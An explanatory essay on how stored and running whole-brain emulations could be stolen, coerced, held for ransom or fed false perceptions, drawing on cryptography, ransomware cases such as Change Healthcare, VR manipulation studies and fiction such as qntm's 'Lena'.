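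The idea builds on the "time-lock puzzles" that the cryptographers Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996. They wanted a puzzle that takes a set amount of time to solve, so they allowed for faster computers and made each step depend on the one before, which stops people from solving it sooner by using many machines at once. Almond sees less need to guard against the use of many machines, because he thinks somebody with enough of them to break the lock early may also have the computing power to recreate the mind.

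The main weakness of the plan is that anyone with enough computing power can open the lock, including a thief. It is also hard to predict how long the lock will hold. Suppose breaking it would take a million years on today's computers. If computers double in speed every two years, they will be able to do the job in one year about 40 years from now. If they double in speed every year, they will reach that point in about 20 years. A mathematical shortcut could let someone open the lock even sooner.

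The more conventional choice is to use a strong key and keep it safe for decades, guarding it against both theft and loss. As with backups, extra copies help against loss but make theft easier. Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, eases this tradeoff by splitting the key among several holders. With five trustees and a threshold of three, any three can rebuild the key together, but two who combine their shares learn nothing about it. The family could lose two shares and still recover the file. Eventually trustees will die, merge or lose interest, so the remaining ones have to issue new shares before fewer than three are left.

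Splitting the key would also help protect the file if the storage company went bankrupt. If the company never held enough shares of the key to rebuild it, its creditors could sell only encrypted data, and the buyer would have to persuade three trustees to help start the emulation. If the trustees destroyed enough of their shares, every encrypted copy would become unreadable at once, including those on lost backups and discarded drives. Splitting the key protects the file only in storage, because the host needs the key to run the emulation and a dishonest operator could keep a copy of it.

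## What would it take to run a stolen mind?

A stolen mind file does nothing until somebody runs it. To run it, a thief would need a complete file, the decryption keys if it is encrypted, software that can interpret it, a computer with enough memory and speed, and a simulated body in simulated surroundings.

| Requirement | What might stop a thief | What weakens the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Complete mind file | Its size, and storage spread over many drives | Cheaper drives and faster links |
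| Keys | Nobody can guess a strong key | Bribery, coercion, careless storage |
| Emulation software | At first, perhaps only a few organisations have a version that works | A single leak would serve for every stolen mind |
| Memory and processing | Only the largest computers are big enough | Falling prices, though memory improves slowly |
| Body and environment | A mind deprived of sensation deteriorates within days | Free simulation tools, and frequent restarts |

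Cheaper hardware would make file size and computing power smaller obstacles for a thief, but it wouldn't help them guess a strong key or get software that nobody has written.

### The file, the software and the body

A thief who missed some of the drives could try to fill the gaps with typical synapses. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses in which every synapse is a guess, generated randomly from the rough pattern of connections between regions in MRI scans. The software can regenerate synapses when it needs them instead of storing them, which helped to cut memory use to 21.8% of the original in a test on a small part of the model. This works because the model doesn't depend on having particular synapses. A person's memories presumably do, so guesswork would leave the thief with a damaged or partly generic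 mind.

Software is a strong barrier today because nobody has a program that can run a human brain scan. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an online essay, says that "a perfect scan is useless without a functional model to run it". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away, so a thief who stole a complete scan now might have to store it for that long.

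The barrier would weaken quickly once somebody had working software, because the same program could run many different people. Neuroscientists already give away simulators such as NEURON and NEST. An owner could make a thief's task somewhat harder by storing minds in a private format. The simplest neuron models track one variable per neuron, while more detailed ones track four or more in each of several segments, so a file written for one model may lack numbers that another needs. But an organisation that runs emulations would probably keep the software near the files, and an intruder could take both.

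The simulated body might matter less to a thief than to the owner. Zanichelli and colleagues argue for reproducing the original body closely because people's movements are tuned to their own limbs and hormones affect mood and temperament. Against this, they note that people lose limbs, or have a cochlea replaced, without losing their memories or becoming somebody else. A generic body would probably be good enough for a thief who wanted a conversation, but not for one who wanted a surgeon's manual skill. Free tools for simulating bodies already exist, and *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a model of a worm's movement circuit that exchanges signals continuously with a simulated body and surroundings. A thief could also avoid long-term instability by running the emulation for an hour at a time and restarting it from the file before it deteriorated.

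### How long would computing power stay scarce?

Nobody knows how much computing a human emulation would need, because nobody knows how much biological detail it would have to include. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a range from the 2008 roadmap of 10^15 to 10^30 calculations per second. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, can do about 1.7 × 10^18. A thief would need less than a thousandth of that capacity at the low end of the range, and more than 500 billion such machines at the high end.

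The memory required is easier to estimate. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) assumes 10^15 synapses and calculates that storing their strengths alone would take about a petabyte. Feng and colleagues needed at least 4,608 nodes of a Chinese supercomputer for their whole-brain model, which together have about 2.7 petabytes of memory. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, slightly too little for a 6-petabyte synapse list.

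The thief's 200 hard drives could store that list but would be far too slow to run the emulation. If each drive reads 250 megabytes per second, reading the whole list once would take 33 hours. If the average neuron fires once a second, the computer has to go through the list about once per subjective second, so a subjective minute would take nearly three months.

Slow improvement in memory speed could also keep a stolen mind hard to run for longer. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has roughly tripled every two years, while the speed at which chips can read their memory has grown only 1.6-fold. The human-scale simulation by Lu and colleagues used 14,012 graphics chips and ran about a hundred times slower than real time, so running it in real time would take roughly 1.4 million of those chips, even if they could exchange data without delay. After 20 years of progress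 at the historical rates, a thief would need 24 chips if processing speed were the only limit, but about 12,700 if memory speed were the limit.

Better designs could shorten the wait. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard model of a small patch of cortex that ran 22.7 times faster than real time on commercial chips that keep their memory right next to the processor cores. The patch has only about 80,000 neurons, roughly a millionth of a human brain, and larger networks spend much more of their time passing signals between chips. Software that recalculates a synapse only when a signal arrives, instead of 10,000 times a second, could save another factor of a hundred or more.

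DataPacRat's *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015) is a story in the form of a help page for a mind that anyone can download in 2040. Its endnotes make an early attempt to forecast the price of the hardware, assuming a mind of 100 petabytes, a size borrowed from another fictional setting. The processors fall from $91 million in 2015 to $58 in 2040, and the memory from $1 billion to $20,000. The forecast implies 13 cents per gigabyte of memory in 2025, and the real price that year was more than ten times higher. The price of memory is therefore holding thieves back for longer than forecast, but a delay of a decade or two would not help much if the file stays sensitive for a century.

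Some thieves would not need a fast computer. An emulation running at a hundredth of normal speed would take about 17 hours to hold a ten-minute conversation, which would be no great obstacle to an intelligence service that wanted one name. A company that wanted a worker would get less than five minutes of labour from each eight-hour day, so a shortage of computing power would protect people from forced labour for longer than it protected their secrets.

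### Would anyone notice the copy?

The recorded person might never find out that a stolen copy is running. Starting a copy doesn't change the original file or send a signal to any other copy. As long as scanning destroys the brain, the person is also dead, so only the family, the storage company or an authorized emulation could notice.

Nobody has had to search for a secret emulation, so the evidence is argument and fiction. In the fictional *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, the copies try to keep a census of themselves. They count 2,387 running copies and another 182 that have failed to check in, which they presume or know to be paused or deleted. They say it is "downright impossible" to count copies that never contacted the outside world. That seems right, since a register can only list copies that somebody reports.

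A secret copy could give itself away through what it knows. If a competitor suddenly started using an engineer's unpublished method, her colleagues might suspect that somebody was running a copy of her. But they could not easily rule out ordinary espionage, or that the competitor had developed the method independently.

Security teams already plant fake passwords that set off an alarm when anybody tries them, and a person could memorise one before a scan. But the stolen copy would also know about the trap and might reveal it under pressure. The fictional LoadBear worked out secret passwords for recognising himself, which stopped being secret once he published his mind. A planted password would work better if the person believed it was real and only the storage company knew it was fake. The person would have to agree in advance to be deceived.

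Unusual demand for computing is the most promising clue that someone is running a stolen mind in the early years, when only a few sites could run a human emulation. A data centre might also be able to recognise a brain simulation from its traffic without reading any of the data. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, each process sent messages to about 19,000 others on average, and the average message was only 357 bytes. Training an AI model usually involves much larger and more regular transfers. But Feng and colleagues made their simulation faster by bundling small messages into larger ones, which would also make the pattern harder to recognise. A government running a stolen mind on its own supercomputer would have no reason to report itself, and if the hardware ever became as cheap as it is in the LoadBear story, the demand would be too small to stand out.

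The copy might also send a message. A thief could prevent this by keeping it offline, but many jobs require contact with other people. A copy answering customers' questions could slip in a phrase that an old friend would recognise if they saw it. The thief could have another program rewrite everything the copy wrote, though this would make the work somewhat worse. Copies that only answered the thief's questions would have no such chance, so victims of interrogation would probably be harder to find than victims of forced labour.

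### Could a copy protect itself by refusing?

LoadBear's scheme relies on each copy's ability to refuse to cooperate. He offers his mind to everybody because more copies mean a better chance that at least one survives. In return, whoever starts a copy must not torture it or impose unreasonable debt on it, and must either give it a fair chance to pay off what it owes or free it. They must also allow it uncensored contact with at least one outside body from a list that includes the government of Canada. If they block that contact, the copy treats the agreement as broken and stops cooperating.

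One argument is that a captor would lose money by running a stolen mind. The captor would have to pay for computing time and electricity, and a copy that refused to work would earn nothing. Even a frightened copy would do only enough to avoid punishment, whereas one that kept some of its earnings would have a reason to work well. To keep the copy secret, the captor would eventually have to delete it, and could face charges of kidnapping or murder.

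The scheme needs every copy to refuse, even though a single copy would often do better by giving in because its captor can delete it. All the copies start from the same file and would presumably respond similarly to the same threat, so a captor who knew that they always refused would have no reason to start one. LoadBear also wants a long record of keeping his word, because people will be more willing to run him if they trust him.

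This might work if a captor had only one chance, but he can restart from the same file as often as he likes. When a copy refuses, he can stop it, start another and try a different story, bribe or threat. He can use what he learned from earlier attempts, which the new copy doesn't remember. LoadBear's terms forbid returning a copy to an earlier state without its consent, but a thief who has already ignored the terms can ignore this one too.

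Retries also make the price of overcoming refusal easy to calculate. If each attempt costs $50 in computing and one in a thousand succeeds, the captor should expect to spend about $50,000 to get one cooperative copy. He could then start any number of workers from a snapshot of that copy, so refusal would deter him only if their combined value were less than $50,000.

"Lena", a 2021 short story by the British writer qntm, imagines such a process as an industry. It is written as an encyclopedia article about a scan of a man named Miguel Acevedo, which people all over the world copy and run. Operators have learned from years of trial and error how to make a new copy cooperate, including which false date to give it. A copy's performance on menial work drops and it rebels after a few hundred hours, but the operator can then start another, so its resistance hampers the work without stopping it.

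In an online discussion, *Lena by qntm (2021)*, a reader asks why the story's operators repeat the cooperation procedure instead of doing it once and saving the result. The reader concludes that the story is a parable about slavery and labour rights, not meant as a prediction. That reading is probably right, but the objection also implies that a real captor could be in a stronger position than the fictional ones.

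Refusal would still have some force in long jobs whose results are hard to check. A captor could reset a copy that translates single documents every morning, but resetting one in the middle of a year-long research project would erase everything it had learned since the last snapshot. If the copy discovered the truth about its situation in the tenth month, it could introduce errors too subtle for the captor to find, and he might not know how far back to reset it. Like any employer who can't judge an expert's work, he would have to rely on the copy, but he could also have several copies do the same task and compare the results.

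LoadBear's demand for outside contact offers limited protection, because a captor who controls everything a copy sees and hears could fake the reply from Canada. The scheme also sometimes fails in the story itself. Traffickers alter copies to stop them reporting crimes. The alteration doesn't work as intended, but the twenty altered copies that survive the police raids have no cure.

His low price may protect him better than his threat to refuse. Like the cheap volunteers in Hanson's forecasts, he leaves little profit in coercing an ordinary worker. But this protection requires giving strangers a copy of one's mind.

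### Could the file contain a trap?

If a copy can't protect itself, the owner might try to make the stolen data destroy itself. "Simulated Qualia Mugging", posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, is a fictional story based on this idea, although at least one automated summary presents it as news. In the story, hackers steal the mind file of a billionaire's son and the software that runs it, and a foreign government buys a copy. Its officials threaten to torture the emulation unless the father gives them a secret key to some military software. As the father types, the emulation begins to twitch and fall apart. The company that made the emulation had hidden a failsafe in its software, and the failsafe erases the model from every networked device.

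The trap works only because the captors, in their haste, made no offline copy. A mind file needs a program to erase anything, and that program can reach only storage connected to the computer it runs on. A careful thief would keep one copy on disconnected drives and start another on an isolated machine. If the running copy destroyed itself, the thief would lose a few hours but learn that there was a trap, and could then look for the instructions that caused it. Analysts who study computer viruses routinely work this way.

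An experiment on phones shows how much a spare copy helps an attacker. An owner could set the iPhone 5c to erase its data after ten wrong guesses at the passcode. In 2016 Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University removed the memory chip from one and copied its contents. After every few wrong guesses he restored the saved copy, which reset the count. Trying every four-digit code this way would take less than two days.

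Apple's later phones keep the count of failed passcode attempts in a separate security chip that is much harder to copy, and a trap for a mind file would need something similar. The owner could store the key in such a chip, or on a distant server that released it only after checking who was asking. A thief would then lack the key no matter how many copies of the file he had. But if he broke in while the emulation was running, he could take the decrypted mind from the host's memory without triggering the trap.

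## Could ransomware hold a running emulation hostage?

An intruder who broke into the computers running an emulation could stop it and demand money to restart it, without stealing anything. Criminals already extort companies this way with ransomware, malicious software that locks owners out of their data or machines until they pay. Nobody has attacked an emulation this way, but hospitals and health companies have suffered enough attacks to give a fairly good idea of how such an attack would unfold and whether paying would help.

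### From a stolen password to a stopped mind

One of the best-documented attacks hit Change Healthcare, a company that passes insurance claims and payments between American doctors, pharmacies and insurers. Andrew Witty, chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth, described the attack to the US Senate in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024). On 12 February 2024, criminals used a stolen login to enter through a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. They spread to other systems, copied data and, nine days after getting in, encrypted the company's systems.

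Ransomware attackers usually get in through people more than through software flaws. The security company Sophos (2026) traced 73% of ransomware incidents to malicious email, phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or access) and stolen credentials, and 18% to software flaws. An emulation's technicians would be obvious targets, and the emulation itself might be one too. Hanson expects emulations to have controls for their own speed, connections and security, so a caller posing as the host's support staff might persuade an emulation to grant access. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes an in-person approach, in which gang members disguised as IT staff walked into law offices and copied files from the computers there.

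Coveware, which helps victims deal with extortionists, saw intruders spread from machine to machine in 76% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026. It advises companies to be especially alarmed if an intruder explores near the backups or a hypervisor, a program that runs many virtual computers on one machine. Locking the hypervisor stops them all at once. Somebody who controlled an emulation's supervising layer could stop the emulation in the same way.

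Attackers try to destroy backups because a victim who can restore the data has less reason to pay. With an emulation, an intruder might do better to leave existing snapshots alone and secretly change the key that encrypts new ones. The new snapshots would still be saved on schedule, and the owner might not discover that they were unreadable until trying to restore one. Regular test restarts would catch this, though each test would briefly create a second running copy of the person.

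Most attackers also copy data before they lock it. According to CBS News, ALPHV, or BlackCat, the gang behind the Change Healthcare attack, said it had stolen more than six terabytes. A 100-gigabit link could carry that in eight minutes. A 6-petabyte mind file would take most of a week, but the Change Healthcare intruders had nine days. An extortionist could also falsely claim to have a copy, and the owner might have trouble telling. Today's gangs publish a few stolen files as proof. Somebody able to run a stolen mind could instead send the answer to a question that only the victim could answer.

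Encrypting 6 petabytes would be slow too, but the attacker could avoid most of the work. If the owner already kept the mind file encrypted, the attacker would only need to steal the 32-byte key and delete the owner's copies of it. They could then pause the emulation, save its current state encrypted with their own key, and leave a ransom demand.

A victim may have to rely on several criminals who share the ransom and may not be able to trust each other. In an operation like BlackCat's, according to SecurityWeek, the person who breaks in and steals the data typically gets 80% of the ransom, and the operators who supply the software and negotiate get 20%.

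### What the emulation would lose

A ransomware attack could stop the emulation. The emulation may also lose everything it has experienced since the last clean snapshot, and someone may threaten to publish or run a stolen copy of it.

A stopped emulation would presumably feel nothing, like a person under general anaesthetic. But everyone else would carry on without it, and the harm would depend on how fast they were living. Hanson expects a typical working emulation to run at about 1,000 times human speed. For colleagues running at that speed, a 48-hour stoppage would last 48,000 hours, or about 5.5 years. They would have finished the project the emulation was working on and perhaps half forgotten their missing colleague.

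Losing experience is worse, because the emulation has already lived through the lost time. Suppose an intruder spent ten days in the system before locking it, one day longer than at Change Healthcare, and the owner trusts only snapshots from before the break-in. At this speed, restoring one would erase 10,000 subjective days, or about 27 years, and the emulation might not recognise its own spouse.

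| Speed of the emulation | Subjective time missed in a 48-hour stoppage | Subjective time erased by going back ten days |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth of human speed | 29 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| Human speed | 2 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 times human speed | 5.5 years | 27 years |

If both happened, the fastest emulation in the table would restart about 33 years behind its colleagues. Early emulations would probably run slowly, so they would lose very little subjective time in an attack.

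More frequent snapshots would help little if the owner couldn't trust the recent ones. At 1,000 times human speed, Hanson's rate of one every five subjective minutes means one every 0.3 seconds. Saving a whole 6-petabyte file that often would require 20 petabytes per second, the capacity of 1.6 million 100-gigabit links, so the system would have to save only the changes. With a clean recent snapshot, the emulation would lose five subjective minutes. But if the owner distrusts every snapshot from the last ten days, restoring the emulation would mean going back past nearly three million of them.

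The owner could try to keep the 27 years by rebuilding the host with clean software and loading the newest snapshot, but the intruder may have edited the mind. An ordinary extortionist would have little reason to do this, and making a useful edit would take great skill. The newest readable snapshot would therefore usually be a reasonable choice, and losing 27 years is closer to a worst case than to a likely outcome.

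Emulations might mind the loss less than people would. Hanson expects them to treat the end of a short-lived copy as something they chose not to remember, but it seems a stretch to apply this attitude to 27 years taken by someone else.

A snapshot made shortly before the attack and kept on disconnected storage would prevent most of the loss of experience. It would also let the emulation resume if the owner had another computer to run it on. If only a few computers are large enough, even an owner with a perfect backup might have to wait for the locked machine. Change Healthcare's engineers replaced thousands of laptops and rebuilt the data-centre network, and it took 15 days for 99% of the affected pharmacies to be able to process claims again. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would normally experience 41 years in that time.

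Backups do nothing about a stolen copy.

### What happens when lives depend on the computers

Hospitals provide the best evidence that locking computers can kill people. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) studied ransomware attacks on American hospitals using claims from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. The abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), reports that hospitals treated 17 to 24% fewer patients in the first week of an attack. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34 to 38%.

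Patients who stay in hospital longer tend to be sicker, so the researchers had to separate this from the effect of the attack. An earlier draft of the study by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, also titled *Hacked to Pieces?*, explains the method. It covers 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The researchers compared patients who were in hospital on the day of the attack with patients who had left in the previous five weeks. They then made the same comparison at hospitals that were not attacked and measured how far the two results differed.

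The draft's estimates were less certain than the published figures suggest. The estimated rise in deaths was 21% with one comparison group, which was just short of statistical significance, and 36% with another. The draft also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some of the patients who died might not have lived much longer anyway. But the increase was larger in the 31 most disruptive attacks, as one would expect if the attacks caused it.

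In *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 studies and Reddit posts by patients and staff. They cite Neprash and colleagues' estimate of 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the study period, or about one a month. In a separate study of one attack, the share of cardiac-arrest patients who survived in good neurological condition at neighbouring hospitals fell from 40% to 4.5%. McGlave and colleagues found no general increase in deaths at neighbouring hospitals, but cardiac arrests are a small share of admissions, and surviving one depends on treatment within minutes.

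These deaths are a poor guide to what would happen to an emulation that had stopped completely, because a stored snapshot doesn't get worse while the computers are down, as a hospital patient does. They are a better guide to an attack that locks only some of the programs. Straw and colleagues found that patients were at particular risk if they depended on digital systems and could decline quickly, such as people with diabetes whose glucose sensors stopped working. An emulation would be in a similar position if its body simulator failed while its brain model kept running, so a host should probably pause the brain model as soon as the other programs fail.

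Hospitals also show the value of spare capacity. In the draft study, nearby hospitals took in almost all the emergency patients whom the attacked hospitals could not treat. If an attack disabled a large data centre running thousands of emulations, nearby data centres could take them over only if they had enough idle computers.

### What a ransom buys

Witty decided to pay BlackCat $22 million, but criminals still had Change Healthcare's data. BlackCat's operators apparently kept all the money and shut down without paying the person who had carried out the attack. A month later, a gang called RansomHub said it had four terabytes of the data and demanded another ransom. It then began to publish some of the data, including patients' bills, according to KFF Health News' *New Phase Of Change Healthcare Attack Begins As Hackers Leak Data*. The final count of people affected was 192.7 million, more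 than half the US population, according to PYMNTS's *US Health Dept Says UnitedHealth Hack Impacted 192.7 Million Consumers’ Data*.

Payments to gangs have failed in other cases too. When police took down the LockBit gang in 2024, they found data that victims had paid it to delete. In June 2026 a gang stole customer records from the software company Klue, and somebody reportedly paid for their deletion. Coveware reports that a second gang also had samples of the data and the victims' names. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) describes leaked chat logs from another gang that identify several victims who had paid to keep their attacks out of the news.

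A victim can test a decryption key by opening a file with it, but no test can show that a criminal has deleted every copy. "No payment has ever produced verifiable deletion", according to Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review*. The same would be true of a stolen emulation, and its owner would have more to fear because the thief could threaten to torture the copy.

Refusing to pay doesn't protect the data either. The Independent reports that Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, refused a demand for about 370,000 euros, and the blackmailer, Kivimäki, began publishing patients' records. He then demanded 200 or 500 euros from each patient. Only 20 of his nearly 21,000 blackmail attempts succeeded, according to Dark Reading, so he probably collected no more than 10,000 euros from them. Vastaamo went bankrupt, and Straw and colleagues report that the blackmail contributed to one patient's suicide.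 Someone who stole an emulated therapist could blackmail patients in the same way, which would distress them even if few paid.

### Fewer victims pay, but attacks keep rising

Three companies that track ransomware each counted a record number of attacks in the third quarter of 2026. Comparitech counted 2,627 attacks that criminals claimed (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*). GuidePoint counted 2,760 victims. Check Point counted 2,830 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*).

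The share of ransomware victims who pay has fallen sharply. Veeam's yearly averages dropped from 77% to 24% over seven years. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports 28.8% for 2025, a figure from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis. In the third quarter of 2026, just over 20% of Coveware's cases ended in a payment. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports that the share of GuidePoint's clients who paid fell from 50% to just under 21% in a year, although the lower figure represents only about six of 29 clients.

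Victims are least willing to pay when criminals have copied data without locking anything. In such cases, 19% of victims paid in the third quarter of 2025, according to TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?*, and 15% in the second quarter of 2026. The rate was probably higher around 2021. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% paid in one early campaign against more than 100 organisations. Companies have since learned that paying rarely spares them from notifying customers and regulators.

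These figures probably understate how often people would pay for an emulation. Coveware observes that once a company can restore its operations, its survival no longer depends on the decision to pay. If an emulation had no other snapshot, its survival would be at stake, and relatives might pay even if they did not believe the attacker's promise.

### Who would pay for somebody who has been stopped?

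Unlike some kidnapping victims, a stopped emulation can't tell anyone what it wants. The operator of the host would probably decide whether to pay the ransom, as chief executive Andrew Witty did for UnitedHealth. He told the Senate that the decision, which concerned data rather than a person, was one of the hardest he had ever made.

An operator's interests could differ from the emulation's. The median ransom payment among Coveware's clients in the third quarter of 2026 was $400,000. If an operator could either pay that much for the latest snapshot or restart an old one for free, it might choose the old one and accept the loss of the 27 years between them. The emulation's family might choose differently but lack the money.

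Other copies of the same person could be better advocates. Hanson calls such a group a clan and expects its members to trust one another more than family members do, and to share finances and legal liability. A clan could pay the ransom for a stopped member and would have a good idea of what that member would want. But a rich clan with a reputation for paying would attract more attacks, so it might do better to refuse every demand and spend the money on backups.

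Insurance could cover the ransom, and GuidePoint notes that it can affect whether victims pay. An insurer would have to price lost subjective years. It should also keep the policy off the host's computers, because an intruder who read it would know how much to demand.

The best preparation would be for the person to leave instructions, as patients do before surgery. They could name a negotiator, set a maximum ransom and say how old a snapshot they would accept. The instructions should also cover what to do if the criminals stop answering. In January 2020, a gang disappeared for several weeks during a negotiation with Coveware, then said the whole team had been sick with a virus. If an emulation normally ran at 1,000 times human speed, three weeks of silence would put it 57 years behind colleagues running at the same speed.

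### Should the law forbid payment?

Some governments already restrict ransom payments. North Carolina and Florida forbid state and local bodies to pay, and in 2025 the British government proposed a similar ban for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure.

The main argument for banning ransom payments is that they fund further attacks. Each victim who pays may be acting sensibly, but together they keep ransomware profitable for criminals who will attack somebody else. A ban that almost everybody obeyed would remove the motive. It would also make threats against an operator less useful, because the operator could not legally give in.

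Recent figures give reason to doubt that a ban on ransom payments would deter attacks. Attacks have reached record numbers even though far fewer victims pay, and Chainalysis found that criminals' total income changed little in 2025 because the typical payment grew. A nearly complete ban might still succeed where a partial decline has not, but criminals could respond at first by attacking more victims or making worse threats. A ban would also not stop an attacker who wanted revenge.

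Opponents of a ban can also point to the cost of refusing. In 2023 criminals attacked two large casino companies within days of each other. According to Veeam, one reportedly paid $15 million, while the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million over ten days. Two companies are too few to prove that paying is cheaper. But an emulation whose only snapshots were locked would have more to lose than a casino, because it could not recover without the key. A law that forbade a family to buy that key would be hard to defend and probably hard to enforce. Families might pay in secret, and the police would then know less about the attackers.

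A narrower ban seems easier to justify. The law could forbid paying criminals to delete stolen data or stay silent, which victims cannot verify, but allow paying for a key to the only surviving snapshot once the criminals had shown that the key worked. This exception would reward attackers for destroying every backup, so lawmakers would also need to require hosts to keep at least one recent snapshot offline, encrypted with a key that nobody could reach from the host's network.

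## Could an attacker control what an emulation sees and hears?

An intruder could leave an emulation running and change what it perceives, because everything it perceives arrives as data. If it sees through a robot's camera, the camera turns light into numbers, and software turns those numbers into simulated nerve signals for the brain emulator. An attacker could alter the data at any of these steps or replace the whole scene with an invented one.

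Security researchers have considered similar attacks on living people since at least 2009, when Denning and colleagues described how an attacker might hijack a prosthetic limb, reprogram a brain stimulator or eavesdrop on an implant. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026) finds that security research still lags well behind the devices. The closest experiments involve virtual-reality headsets and brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain or send signals to it.

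### Sensors and nerve signals

An attacker can sometimes fool a sensor without breaking into the computer behind it. *False Reality* (2025) describes attacks that used specially made physical signals to disturb the sensors of five commercial virtual-reality systems. In tests on 20 people, the attacks changed a user's path, manipulated an avatar and caused dizziness. Similar interference could make an emulation steer its robot body into a wall or feel sick.

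Comparing sensor readings would expose a crude attack, for example if the camera showed a still room while the motion sensor registered spinning. A manufacturer could also give each sensor its own secret key. Bagley and colleagues explain that the sensor can then prove its identity by answering a challenge that requires the key. This would detect a substituted camera but not a genuine camera pointed at a screen.

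The software that converts images into nerve signals is another weak point. In *Fuzzing the brain*, Downing, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested programs that turn camera images into electrical stimulation for visual implants. They rotated, blurred, brightened and otherwise altered the images at random, and found many outputs that broke safety limits on charge, total current or the number of active electrodes. This was a safety test rather than an attack, and it was done entirely in simulation. Existing implants also have safeguards that cut off excessive stimulation. A host could similarly cap the strength of signals just before they enter the brain emulator, although an intruder who controlled the host could remove the cap.

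Other researchers have simulated attacks on neurons. *Neuronal Jamming Cyberattack over Invasive BCI Affecting the Resolution of Tasks* (2021) describes an artificial neural network trained to guide a mouse out of a maze. Silencing up to 20 of the network's neurons was enough to stop the mouse getting out. *Eight Reasons Why Cybersecurity on Novel Generations of Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2021) describes how researchers copied such a network's connections into a model of the mouse's visual cortex, then compared silencing neurons with overstimulating them during a simulated 27-second run. Because the wiring came from an artificial network, we can infer little about a real mouse or a person from the figure of 20. But somebody who controlled an emulation's host could target individual neurons far more precisely than an implant can.

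### The simulated surroundings

Replacing the whole scene would give an attacker more control than disturbing one sensor, and people are bad at noticing it. In *Inception Attacks*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) built a copy of a virtual-reality headset's home screen and apps. When a user left an app, their software opened the copy instead of the real home screen. Of 27 people, including some who used headsets every day, only one voiced suspicion. Even after the researchers explained the attack, 13 could not recall anything unusual. All but one of the others blamed ordinary glitches.

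Warning people that their view may be manipulated may not help them much in detecting it. Wombacher, Li and Gugenheimer (2025), in *SwitchAR*, gave 20 people headsets that showed the real room through a camera, then switched the live picture to a 3D reconstruction of the room. Nobody noticed the switch. After the researchers revealed that they had manipulated something, the participants still could not detect the switch in a second run.

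Smaller changes can also steer behaviour. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Is It Real?*, added false objects to what 26 people saw through an Apple Vision Pro headset. They covered a rubbish bin with virtual flowers, and 22 participants could not find the bin and gave up on throwing something away. False obstacles made 23 people take a detour, although only three believed the obstacles were real. Some of the others worried that something solid might be behind the image.

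None of the participants in Wang and colleagues' study suspected an attack at first. They blamed software bugs or assumed the oddity was part of the study, though the cover story about testing apps may have encouraged this. Touch was the most reliable way to spot a fake, but it would help an emulation much less, because an attacker who controlled the environment simulator could make a false wall feel solid.

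An attacker who controlled an emulation's senses could isolate it by removing everyone else from its world, or distress it with a staged disaster. A captor who wanted it to stay useful would do better to give it a convincing room and simulated companions. An independent connection to somebody outside would be the emulation's best way to check whether its surroundings were real, provided the data did not pass through the captured host.

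### Messages and signatures

An attacker who wanted money might only need to change one number. In another demonstration, Yang and colleagues altered a bank transfer inside their copied browser. The user asked to send $1 and saw $1 on the confirmation page, but the bank sent $5. *Illusion Worlds* (2025) reports a related attack in a social virtual world, in which an invisible object intercepted what users entered without any of the 30 participants noticing.

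The same trick could put an emulation's signature on a false contract. A digital signature is a number calculated from a document and the signer's secret key, and is valid only for that exact document. Suppose an emulation reads a contract to borrow $1,000 and agrees to sign, but the attacker sends the signing program a version for $100,000. The signature on the larger loan would be mathematically valid, so the lender would have no reason to doubt it. A separate signing device could prevent this by reporting the amount to a trusted person outside the host and signing only if they approve.

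Forged conversations are harder to produce, especially if the victim knows the person being imitated. Yang and colleagues had an interviewer ask 12 people four questions in virtual reality, and replaced the live voice with recordings for the last two questions. Ten participants suspected nothing, and the two who did were among the four who knew the interviewer well. One had asked for clarification and got no answer, and the other found a reply too generic.

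An interactive imitation would avoid the first mistake and perhaps the second. An attacker who had also stolen the friend's mind file could force a copy of the friend to hold the conversation. Asking about a shared memory would then prove nothing, because the copy would remember it too.

Hanson expects that emulations can usually verify whom they are dealing with. Each person would typically sign their messages with a secret key, so an attacker who controlled only the network could block a friend's messages but not forge them. But an attacker who controlled the host computer could show the emulation a forged message and falsely tell it that the signature was valid.

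### Listening in

Encrypting an emulation's calls would not keep them private from somebody who could read its brain activity. Consumer headsets already allow a limited form of this eavesdropping on people. Mandal, Arisoy and colleagues (2026), in *BrainPhone*, recorded electrical signals from the scalps of 20 people as they spoke and listened to digits. Without using audio, their software identified 88% of the spoken digits and 86% of the heard ones, compared with 10% for random guessing. Four electrodes worked better than all 14. An app can often get these signals without permission to use the microphone.

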